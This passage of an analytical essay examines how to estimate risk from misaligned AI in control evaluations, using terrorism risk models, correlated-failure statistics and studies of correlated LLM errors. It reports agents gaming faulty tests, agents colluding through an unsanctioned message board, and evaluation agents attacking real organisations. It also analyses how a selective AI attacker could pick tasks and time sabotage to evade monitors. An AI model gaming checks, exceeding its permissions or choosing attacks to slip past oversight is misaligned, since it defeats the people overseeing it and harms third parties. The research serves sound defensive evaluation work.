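Security analysts met the problem of selective attackers in terrorism. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US government's emergency management agency, describes as widely used the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) gives the usual definitions of threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs) and consequence (the loss from a successful attack). Anthropic's formula for the risk from misaligned models is also a product of three terms.

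Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its terms. In the 20-environment example, the partly informed attacker acts on 8.75% of all tasks, and the average chance of success over all tasks is 5%. Multiplying the two gives about 440 successes in 100,000 tasks, but the true figure is 4,000. The error grows if the attacker also prefers tasks where a success does the most damage, because consequence is then correlated with threat as well.

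The formula would give the right answer if vulnerability meant the success rate on the attacks this attacker makes. It attacks on 8.75% of the 100,000 tasks and succeeds in 45.7% of those attacks, which gives 4,000 successes. But a developer doesn't know this success rate before deployment. A control evaluation with an attack on every task measures the success rate of an attacker that doesn't choose its tasks.

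Cox also objected that the formula's scores cannot show how best to divide a defensive budget, and that its three inputs are subjective and ambiguous. Cox preferred models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and picks the defence that leads to the least damage.

### Attackers who wait

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives several small examples of how the formula can go wrong. In one, the chance of success varies from day to day, and the attacker strikes only on days when that chance reaches some threshold. A patient attacker sets the threshold close to 1, and an impatient one sets it lower. The probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs, then depends on the attacker's patience, which does not appear in the formula.

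Suppose, to put numbers on this, that each day's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

| Attacker's threshold | Attacks in 100 days | Success rate | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 75% | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 99.5% | 1 | 0.005 |

An evaluator who tested on random days would measure 50% regardless of the attacker's threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of successes, but it reduces the number of failures much faster. An attacker who fears discovery more than delay would therefore choose a high threshold.

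In two other examples, the attacker knows the defender's estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. If the attacker avoids the top two because it expects strong defences there, and the bottom two because it expects them to fail, it will always choose the middle one. The ranking is self-defeating, because the attacks at the top have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead trusts the experts and tries the attack they consider most likely to succeed, the ranking is self-fulfilling, and a random ranking would have predicted the attack just as well. An AI system could react in either way only if it knew or could guess its evaluators' conclusions.

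### Attackers who know more than the defender

Brown and Cox also show that secrecy does not solve the problem. In their main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. In a standard analysis, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B.

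But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. With probability 60% it learns that B would succeed, and attacks there. Otherwise it tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected number of lives saved is:

- 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 if the defender protects only against B;
- 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 if the defender protects lightly against both.

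The standard analysis leads to the worse choice, even though its probabilities were correct given what the defender knew. This result depends on how much the attacker can learn. If the attacker's research could only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, the attacker would choose B in every case and the standard analysis would lead to the better choice.

Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can investigate both attacks fully and strikes only if at least one would work, which has a probability of 72%. They describe this as the case with the lowest risk for the defender, because in the other cases some attack is certain. By their own figures, however, full information makes an attack less likely but deaths more likely. Every attack by the fully informed attacker succeeds, so the probability of a successful attack is 72%. An attacker who knows no more than the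 defender always tries B and succeeds 60% of the time.

Their last example uses invented records of past attacks. Some of the attackers were highly trained and the rest were not, but the defender sees only the totals.

| Attackers | Attack A: successes | Attack B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| All (what the defender sees) | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
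| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

B is the easier attack for both groups. A's overall success rate is about four times B's only because the elite attackers nearly always chose A. A defender who strengthened the defences against A would push attackers towards B, roughly doubling the success rate within each group.

AI developers could make the same mistake if they pooled results from red teams of different skill. If the strongest red team worked mostly on one kind of task, that kind would look the most vulnerable, and the developer might add safeguards there instead of on tasks that are actually more vulnerable.

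### The case for estimating anyway

Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues, who had defended probabilistic risk analysis, which breaks a risk into events and estimates a probability for each. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, had criticised the government's use of the method to assess bioterrorism risk.

Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt, but argue that every probability depends on some state of knowledge. They say an analyst can estimate the probabilities from current defences and what is known of the attackers' aims and abilities, then estimate them again after the defences change. They claim only that the resulting expected loss is a useful "first-order indicator", and they recommend using several kinds of model because none covers everything.

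When analysts avoid numbers, they and their readers can take the same phrase to mean very different probabilities. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of its senior authors had meant a 65% chance, but readers at the State Department understood something much lower. The other authors had meant chances ranging from 20% to 80%.

Models of the attacker's decisions also have weaknesses. The committee had proposed assuming that attackers always make the choice that best serves their objectives. Ezell and colleagues reply that defenders can rarely tell whether an attacker has noticed a new defence, let alone changed its plans because of it. They would therefore show decision-makers both the baseline and the revised estimate.

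This defence partly holds for AI too. A developer has to decide whether to deploy a system even if nobody knows how well it would choose its targets. A measured success rate of 5% is a sensible baseline, provided the developer states that it applies to attacks on every task and then works out how much higher the rate could be for an attacker that chooses its tasks.

Brown and Cox's reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), focuses on the step from baseline to revision. Analysts cannot base their estimates on information that only attackers have. Ezell and Collins had objected that toy examples do not prove that the alternative methods would work at the scale of real terrorism. Brown and Cox answer that one counterexample refutes a general claim, and that correlations left out of the formula can reverse its rankings.

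The counterexample shows that the formula can mislead, but not how often it does. Ezell and colleagues made a fairly modest claim, and a rough indicator can remain useful despite exceptions. But these exceptions weaken their position because they arise whenever an attacker has useful private information and acts on it, which is what a competent attacker tries to do.

In its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), the National Research Council agreed with the critics about the calculation. It found the product well suited to natural hazards such as floods, where engineers have long records and the river does not respond to the height of the levee. For terrorism, it judged the product "not an adequate calculation tool", because the three terms usually depend on one another. It accepted that analysts could in principle estimate probabilities that capture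 this dependence and still multiply them, but it saw no similarly simple way to represent feedback, where a choice that changes one term also changes the others. The Council's judgment is not wholly independent, because Ezell and colleagues were responding to one of its earlier committees.

### How well can AI systems recognise their chances?

Unlike counter-terrorism analysts, AI developers can run experiments on the possible attacker. But researchers have mostly measured whether models can predict their own success on ordinary tasks, which is related to recognising a good attack opportunity but is a different skill.

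In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they could not. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models showed an improving trend.

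In a second experiment, the models were offered nine tasks in a row, gaining a dollar for each one they solved and losing a dollar for each one they tried and failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high, and many models accepted too many tasks as a result. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models, became much more selective after a few failures and earned more. Most of that gain came from accepting fewer tasks, as they hardly improved at telling which tasks they could solve.

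In the third experiment, models attempted longer software tasks and gave a new estimate after every step. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. Barkan and colleagues conclude that models' poor self-knowledge limits the current risk from several kinds of misaligned behaviour, but warn that this self-knowledge could improve rapidly.

Later studies also found models overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), a Gemini model estimated its success rate at 77% after finishing its tasks, when the true rate was 22%. *Blind Spots* (2026) found gaps of 13 to 41 percentage points between predicted and actual success on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident model, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was the most.

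These results are less reassuring than they look, because an overconfident attacker can still choose its tasks well. If a system overestimates its chance of success by 30 percentage points on every task, its ranking of the tasks doesn't change, and it can still pick the ten best. Overconfidence does harm an attacker that acts whenever its estimate passes a threshold, because it will act too often.

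Training can also improve a model's ability to recognize when it will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state at each step how likely it was to complete its task, and rewarded it when the estimate matched the outcome. The tasks came from text-based games and a simulated web shop. Before training, the model gave a step from a successful attempt higher confidence than a step from a failed one 46% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After training, it did so 68% to 85% of the time. The 10% of steps with the highest confidence led to success about 4.3 times as often as the average step.

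Part of that improvement can be explained by the position of a step within the task and the length of the model's output. Hathidara found that these two factors predicted success about as well as the trained confidence did in the two games. After a correction for both, the trained model's figures were 63% to 81%, still clearly better than guessing. In further experiments with a live agent, the trained model could recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Recognising which tasks it would fail is the more useful ability for a selective attacker.

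The attacker in the 20-environment example is considerably better than this. It recognises 80% of the vulnerable tasks with a 5% false alarm rate. If the scores of vulnerable and other tasks follow two bell curves of equal width, it must rank a vulnerable task above one that isn't vulnerable about 96% of the time. An attacker that ranked them correctly only 68% to 85% of the time, with the same false alarm rate, would recognise 16% to 43% of the vulnerable tasks. Even this weaker attacker would succeed in 15% to 31% of its attacks, which is three to six times the measured rate of 5%.

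Judging whether sabotage would go unnoticed is a different ability from predicting success on a shopping task, and Barkan and colleagues propose measuring it directly in control evaluations. *Attack Selection in Agentic AI Control Evaluations Meaningfully Decreases Safety*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that measured safety falls when simulated attackers are selective, but describes the reductions as upper bounds on the effect.

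### The cost of waiting

A selective attacker passes up opportunities in the hope of better ones, which can leave it worse off. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice for states that hold a secret means of entering a rival's computers. Using it now may reveal it, but the rival may also happen to fix the vulnerability while the state waits. In the model, waiting is better when the most important occasions are rare and the means of entry is likely to keep working. Acting at once is better when all occasions matter about equally or the means of entry may soon stop working.

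An AI system may have only a short time to wait for a better opportunity to attack. Its developer can replace it with a newer model, change its safeguards or move it to other work, and each of these changes may remove an opportunity that the system had passed over. Frequent changes would give a rational attacker more reason to act earlier, on worse odds.

The opportunity may also never come. Suppose a system acts only when success is almost certain, and one task in 100,000 offers such an opportunity. In a deployment of 100,000 tasks, there is a 37% chance that no such task appears and the system does no harm. In a deployment of a million tasks, that chance falls to about 0.005%. Strict selection therefore protects small deployments much more than large ones.

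### One success or many

Whether a selective attacker does more harm than an indiscriminate one depends on how the harm accumulates and how the developer responds to failed attacks. The next table uses the earlier 20-environment example with 100,000 tasks and assumes that the vulnerable tasks arrive in random order. The third column also assumes that the developer notices the first failed attack and withdraws the system.

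| Attacker | Chance that the first attack succeeds | Expected successes before the first failure | Successes if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on every task | 5% | 0.05 | 5,000 |
| Attacks on a random one in a thousand | 5% | 0.05 | 5 |
| Recognises 80%, with 5% false alarms | 46% | 0.84 | 4,000 |
| Recognises every vulnerable task | 100% | 5,000 (it never fails) | 5,000 |

Some harm builds up over many successes, as when a system slightly falsifies thousands of research results, any one of which may do little damage. When nobody intervenes, an attacker with partial recognition does less of this harm than one that attacks on every task, because it misses a fifth of the vulnerable tasks. Other harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), takes only one success. The chance of at least one success then matters far more than the total,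 and if the developer reacts to the first failure, partial recognition raises that chance from 5% to 46%.

A quick reaction therefore changes the comparison for both kinds of harm. It stops the indiscriminate attacker almost at once, while the partly informed attacker gets about 16 times as many successes before its first failure. This advantage shrinks if failed attacks often go unnoticed, because an indiscriminate attacker can then keep attacking after it fails.

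Attacking less often doesn't necessarily reduce total harm either, if the attacker can recognise where a success would do the most damage. In the earlier example of unequal harm, one task in 10,000 was highly dangerous. A system that attacked on all 100,000 tasks would do about 91,000 units of harm in expectation, compared with about 90,000 for a system that attacked only on the ten dangerous tasks.

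## Why do failures on different tasks happen together?

In the 20-environment example, all fifty successful attacks came from the same environment. Failures can cluster like this because some tasks are hard to protect, whoever builds the safeguards. Many tasks may also rely on one component, such as a model, a software library or a network setting, so that a single flaw exposes them all, or AI agents may copy one another. The right remedy depends on the cause. Replacing a monitoring model with another company's can remove a flaw specific to the first, but it won't help on tasks that are hard for every model or stop agents from copying one another.

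### Shared difficulty

Suppose two teams each build a check for sabotage, and an attack gets through only if both checks miss it. If each check misses about 4% of attacks, multiplying the two rates suggests that both miss 0.16%. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that such estimates are usually too low. They studied critical software for which several teams each write a version of the same program and the system uses the majority's answer, but the same mathematics applies to checks.

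Let θ be the chance that a newly built check misses an attack on a particular task. Because the teams work separately, one check's result on that task has no effect on the other's, and both miss with probability θ². Over all tasks, the chance that both miss is the average of θ², or E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between tasks, equals E[θ²] − E[θ]². Therefore

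P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Multiplying the two miss rates gives E[θ]², which leaves out the variance of θ. That variance is positive unless every task is equally difficult, so when difficulty varies, separately built checks fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the two teams never communicate.

| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Chance that one check misses | Chance that both miss |
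|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 30% | 9% |
| All | 100% | 3.9% | 0.91% |

If these two checks failed independently, both would miss the same attack 0.15% of the time (3.9% × 3.9%), but this happens about six times as often. The second check therefore cuts missed attacks by a factor of about four, rather than the 26 the developer would have expected. About 99% of the joint misses occur on hard tasks.

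*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) attributes the result to differences in task difficulty. If one check has missed an attack, the task is probably hard. In the table, hard tasks are a tenth of the total but account for 77% of the first check's misses. Once that check has missed, the chance that the other also misses rises from 3.9% to 23%.

The correlation comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, and a high failure rate alone doesn't produce it. If two checks each missed 30% of attacks on every task, they would both miss 9% of attacks, as independence predicts. Small differences in difficulty have little effect. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% for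 independent fair coins.

The effect is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. Eckhardt and Lee made up a population of programs that they considered realistic. All the programs handle the same 98.98% of inputs correctly, and even on the worst inputs only one program in ten fails. The average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If five such programs voted and their failures were independent, the failure rate would be more than 100,000 times lower than that of a single program, but the true improvement is only about a hundredfold. To get below one failure in a billion, the system needs 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

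The same formula applies to two different tasks in one environment. Let θ now be the chance that an attack succeeds on a task in a given environment. If a developer picks an environment at random and takes two tasks from it, attacks on both succeed with probability E[θ²]. In the 20-environment example, θ is 1 in one environment and 0 in the others, so this probability is 5%. If the developer picks an environment separately for each task, the probability is 0.25%.

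### An experiment with 27 programs

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of how much difficulty varies in practice. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a direct test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another.

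Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect more than one to fail in about 127 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

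Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Some students, for example, checked for only one of the two angles (0° and 180°) at which three points lie on a straight line. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second one did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when rounding matters. This made their programs fail between 71 and 206 times each, but only eight cases made more than one of them fail. The same mistake can therefore make programs fail on different cases, depending on the code around it.

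A common education doesn't seem to explain why the programs shared faults, since each shared fault examined at first appeared in programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the mistakes that others made.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them. The question is topical again because AI has made code easier to produce. According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, people have started experimenting with producing many versions of one program.

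Redundancy still helped in the experiment. Littlewood and colleagues note that systems in which three of the programs voted were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But reliability varied greatly, and some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A developer who adds a second check can therefore expect an improvement, but has to measure its size.

Deliberate variety could do better. Littlewood and colleagues describe a later model in which the two teams must use different methods, so that a task has difficulty θ_A under one method and θ_B under the other. The chance that both fail is then

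E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the tasks that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair is more reliable than independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Superficial differences between the methods are unlikely to produce one. In a follow-up study of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

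### Shared components

The students wrote separate programs, but a company that deploys a thousand AI agents often deploys a thousand copies of one model, so every copy has the same weaknesses. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses, since developers train them on similar data with similar methods.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often.

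More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. This makes it harder for a developer to find two monitors that are both accurate and independent. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

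Correlated errors distort evaluations when one model grades another, because a grader that shares the other model's mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially models from the grader's own company. They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview when each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, compared with about 0.3% if the firms ranked them at random. Some of this agreement between firms may be justified, since firms that judge well would reject many of the same weak applicants.

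In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten agents, all copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, trade on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between the agents' errors was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always fail together. By a standard formula for correlated samples, the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. That number was almost the same with 5, 20 or 40 agents, and the market was never more accurate than a single agent.

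Copies of a model that answered separately had an average correlation of 0.68 across four families of models, almost the same as the agents that could see the market price and so might have influenced one another. Mixing models from different families helped, but not by much. The correlation for those pairs was 0.40, which would make ten agents worth about 2.2 independent forecasters.

### Is the model or the question responsible?

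Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the amount of excess agreement depends on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models. The 2025 study, which Garg also co-wrote, uses a baseline that treats all the wrong options for a question as equally tempting. But if one wrong option misleads almost anyone, independent models will often choose it.

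Jo and colleagues reanalysed both sets of questions with a statistical model from educational testing. It assigns each language model an ability and each answer option a difficulty, then predicts how often two language models would agree if nothing else linked them. Once they accounted for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than predicted.

Jo and colleagues also prove that an analyst can always make the models look independent by adding enough hidden question features to the baseline. The measured correlation also depends on which models are compared. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no apparent excess correlation, because the method treated whatever those models all got wrong as difficult. The correlation emerged as they added other companies' models. In a more detailed analysis of the larger set of 349 to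 451 mostly open models, they found two clusters that seemed to follow the models' origins rather than their skill at particular subjects. They take this as evidence that some of the correlation in that set is real.

The link between the two causes is closer than the dispute suggests. When copies of one model answer separately, the correlation between their errors is

Var(θ) / (E[θ] × (1 − E[θ])),

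where θ is that model's own chance of getting a question wrong. A shared model thus has the same mathematical effect as shared difficulty, but the difficulty may be specific to the model. A question can be hard for every copy of Llama and easy for a model from another family.

Experiments that change the model but keep the questions fixed can help separate the effect of the model from the effect of question difficulty. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after preference optimisation, a stage of training that makes a model favour the kinds of answer people prefer. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Because the questions stayed the same, their difficulty alone cannot explain the rise.

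Part of the rise in correlation may have happened because each copy's answers became less random. Copies that always gave the model's most likely answer would be perfectly correlated. When Begin and colleagues made a model's choice of words more random, within a range where accuracy barely changed, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54. They tested models only on two-choice questions from a collection designed around common misconceptions, so the exact figures may not apply to other work.

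A developer can forecast how often two existing monitors will miss the same attack without settling this dispute. The measured rate of joint failure already reflects every cause, as long as the tasks and monitors stay the same. The dispute matters when the developer considers paying for a different monitor, because switching can remove only the part of the correlation that the old monitor caused.

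### Influence between agents

Agents that read one another's work can also fail together because one failure causes the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The rules forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. Agents cheated if they broke these rules to pass the faulty test. Such cheating is less serious than sabotage, but researchers can count it.

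When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the record marked as accepted. Not all of this difference came from the teammate's example, because the teams' instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the teams' instructions and left the record empty, only 4 of 68 team agents cheated. The teams in which someone cheated may also have had problems that made cheating more tempting.

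Another experiment avoided both difficulties by planting cheats in the record and varying only their number.

| OpenAI model | Agents that cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one accepted cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

The effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every trial and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

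Catching a cheat did not reliably stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may look like permission, and that its code also shows other agents how to pass the test. The second explanation would account for copying after a rejection. In another experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but 68% did so when the record added that auditors had later overturned the decision.

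Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Shared difficulty could explain part of that gap, because an agent and its neighbours may all face a problem that makes cheating more likely. But when Vaid gave agents in teams of 7 or 256 an empty record, only 2 of 314 cheated, so influence probably explains most of it. Seeing honest teammates fail could also lead agents to cheat, as 14% did after seeing six of them fail the faulty test. With warnings from honest agents, cheating in the networks was 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

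The evidence that cheating spreads from one task to another is weaker. Among agents that moved to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated on it if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. These results suggest that developers can weaken the link between tasks by starting each one in a fresh conversation, at least for this kind of cheating. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often such chains begin in practice.

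### Incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity evaluation, intending each to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

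All three kinds of link were present. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they had the same reason to look for a way to cheat. They also shared infrastructure through which they could communicate. Agents then influenced one another, turning separate attempts into joint projects. In a random sample of 30 agents' records, METR found that nine agents had received assignments from a single coordinating agent, either directly or through other agents. METR's staff spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, so the details are less certain than the overall pattern.

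An evaluator who treated these runs as independent would have estimated from the 700 attackers that the attack rate was a few percent at most. Among the agents that used the message board, the rate was about 58%. The evaluator could not use either figure to predict what the same agents would do if they were truly isolated.

Influence between agents cannot explain the four break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. They took place in seven runs and involved four models, but each run had only one agent, and Anthropic found no coordination. The runs did share a flaw in their set-up. One outside partner had built all the evaluations, and a wrong setting left the agents connected to the internet although their instructions said they were not. Four of the seven runs were repeats of a single evaluation, and in all four the agent attacked the same real company, which had the same name as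 the fictional target.

Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other incidents of similar severity. It believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the evaluations had been isolated from the internet as intended. But the models also contributed. In a simulation based on one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

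## How much does a test prove when its tasks are correlated?

When one cause decides the outcome of many tasks, evaluators learn little from the tasks after the first. A test of 1,000 highly correlated tasks may provide no more information than a test of 20 independent ones. In deployment, the same correlation lowers the chance of at least one failure but raises the chance of many failures at once.

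### The design effect

Suppose a test has *n* tasks in groups of *m*, such as the 50 tasks from each software environment. A successful attack counts as 1 and a failed one as 0, and each result has variance σ². Any two results in the same group have correlation ρ, and results in different groups are independent.

The number of successes in one group then has variance *m*σ² + *m*(*m*−1)ρσ². The part *m*σ² would be there even if the tasks were unrelated, and the rest arises because each of the *m* tasks is linked to the *m*−1 others. Adding up the groups and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the success rate in the whole test:

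(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

If the tasks were independent, the variance would be σ²/*n*. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish set out in 1965. Dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would provide as much information. The table applies this to two tests of 1,000 tasks each.

| Correlation ρ within an environment | Effective size, 20 environments of 50 tasks | Effective size, 200 environments of 5 tasks |
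|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 671 | 962 |
| 0.1 | 169 | 714 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 333 |
| 1 | 20 | 200 |

Even a weak correlation matters when each environment has many tasks. Adding tasks from the same environments soon helps very little, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of environments divided by ρ. With 20 environments and a ρ of 0.1, the limit is 200.

Education researchers routinely plan for correlation, since students in the same class tend to do well or badly together. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, ρ within a clinical site or teaching programme is typically 0.01 to 0.10. With 20 people per group, a ρ of 0.05 nearly doubles the number of participants a study needs.

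### The corrected interval for the 20 environments

In the 20-environment example, all the results within an environment agreed, so the measured ρ is 1, the design effect is 50, and the effective sample size is 20. The developer effectively observed one vulnerable environment out of 20. The exact 95% interval for one in 20 is about 0.1% to 25%, whereas treating the tasks as independent gave 3.7% to 6.5%. If the system attacked on all 100,000 deployment tasks, the corrected interval would correspond to about 130 to 25,000 successes.

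Correlation would also have weakened the evidence if no attack had succeeded in any of the 20 environments. If each environment were either wholly vulnerable or wholly safe, up to 14% of environments could still be vulnerable. For 1,000 independent tasks, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 0.3%.

The wide interval is right only if the 20 environments are a sample from a much larger number that the deployment will use. If the deployment instead consists of these same 20 environments in equal shares, the developer has already tested all of them. With 95% confidence in each case, at least 94% of attacks work in the vulnerable environment and at most 0.3% on average in the others. This puts the overall rate between about 4.7% and 5.3%, a range even narrower than the naive interval. The economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues have made the general point that whether to adjust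 for groups depends on how researchers drew the sample, and that correlation within the groups is not enough to decide. *GYROval* (2026) applies this point to language models.

The correction is this simple only because ρ is 1, which makes each environment count as one trial. At other values the effective sample size is an approximation, and usually not a whole number. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) advises against putting it into the formula for an exact interval and recommends methods that model the dependence directly. One of these, the beta-binomial model, lets the success rate vary from group to group. For a clean test of 20 groups of 50 with a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size of 169 gives an upper bound of about 1.8%, while the beta-binomial model gives half that, about 0.9%. Both are well above the 0.3% bound for 1,000 independent trials.

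Kaur adds that clustering always makes a clean result more likely for a given success rate. If the true success rate is 1%, the chance that no attacks succeed in a test of 1,000 independent tasks is 0.004%. If the tasks instead fall into 20 groups of 50, the chance is about 3% at a ρ of 0.1 and 82% at a ρ of 1.

### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators don't need to know ρ in advance to adjust for groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, into language-model evaluation. The calculation has three steps:

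1. Subtract the test's average score from each result.
2. Add up these differences within each group, and square each group's total.
3. Add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of tasks.

If results within a group are unrelated, their positive and negative differences from the overall mean tend to cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. If the results agree, the differences add up to large group totals, which increase the clustered standard error. In the 20-environment example, the vulnerable environment has a total of 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 and each of the others has 50 × (−0.05) = −2.5. The clustered standard error is 4.9 percentage points, compared with 0.7 when the groups are ignored.

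Miller calculated the ordinary and clustered errors for Anthropic models on three published tests. On a reading comprehension test that asks many questions about each passage, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one. It was nearly twice as large on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, but only 10% larger on another reading comprehension test. Two tests with the same format can therefore need very different adjustments, so the size of the adjustment has to be calculated from the data.

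The usual next step is to take an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, which assumes that the average follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). In the example, this interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%. A negative success rate is impossible, and the upper end is far too low.

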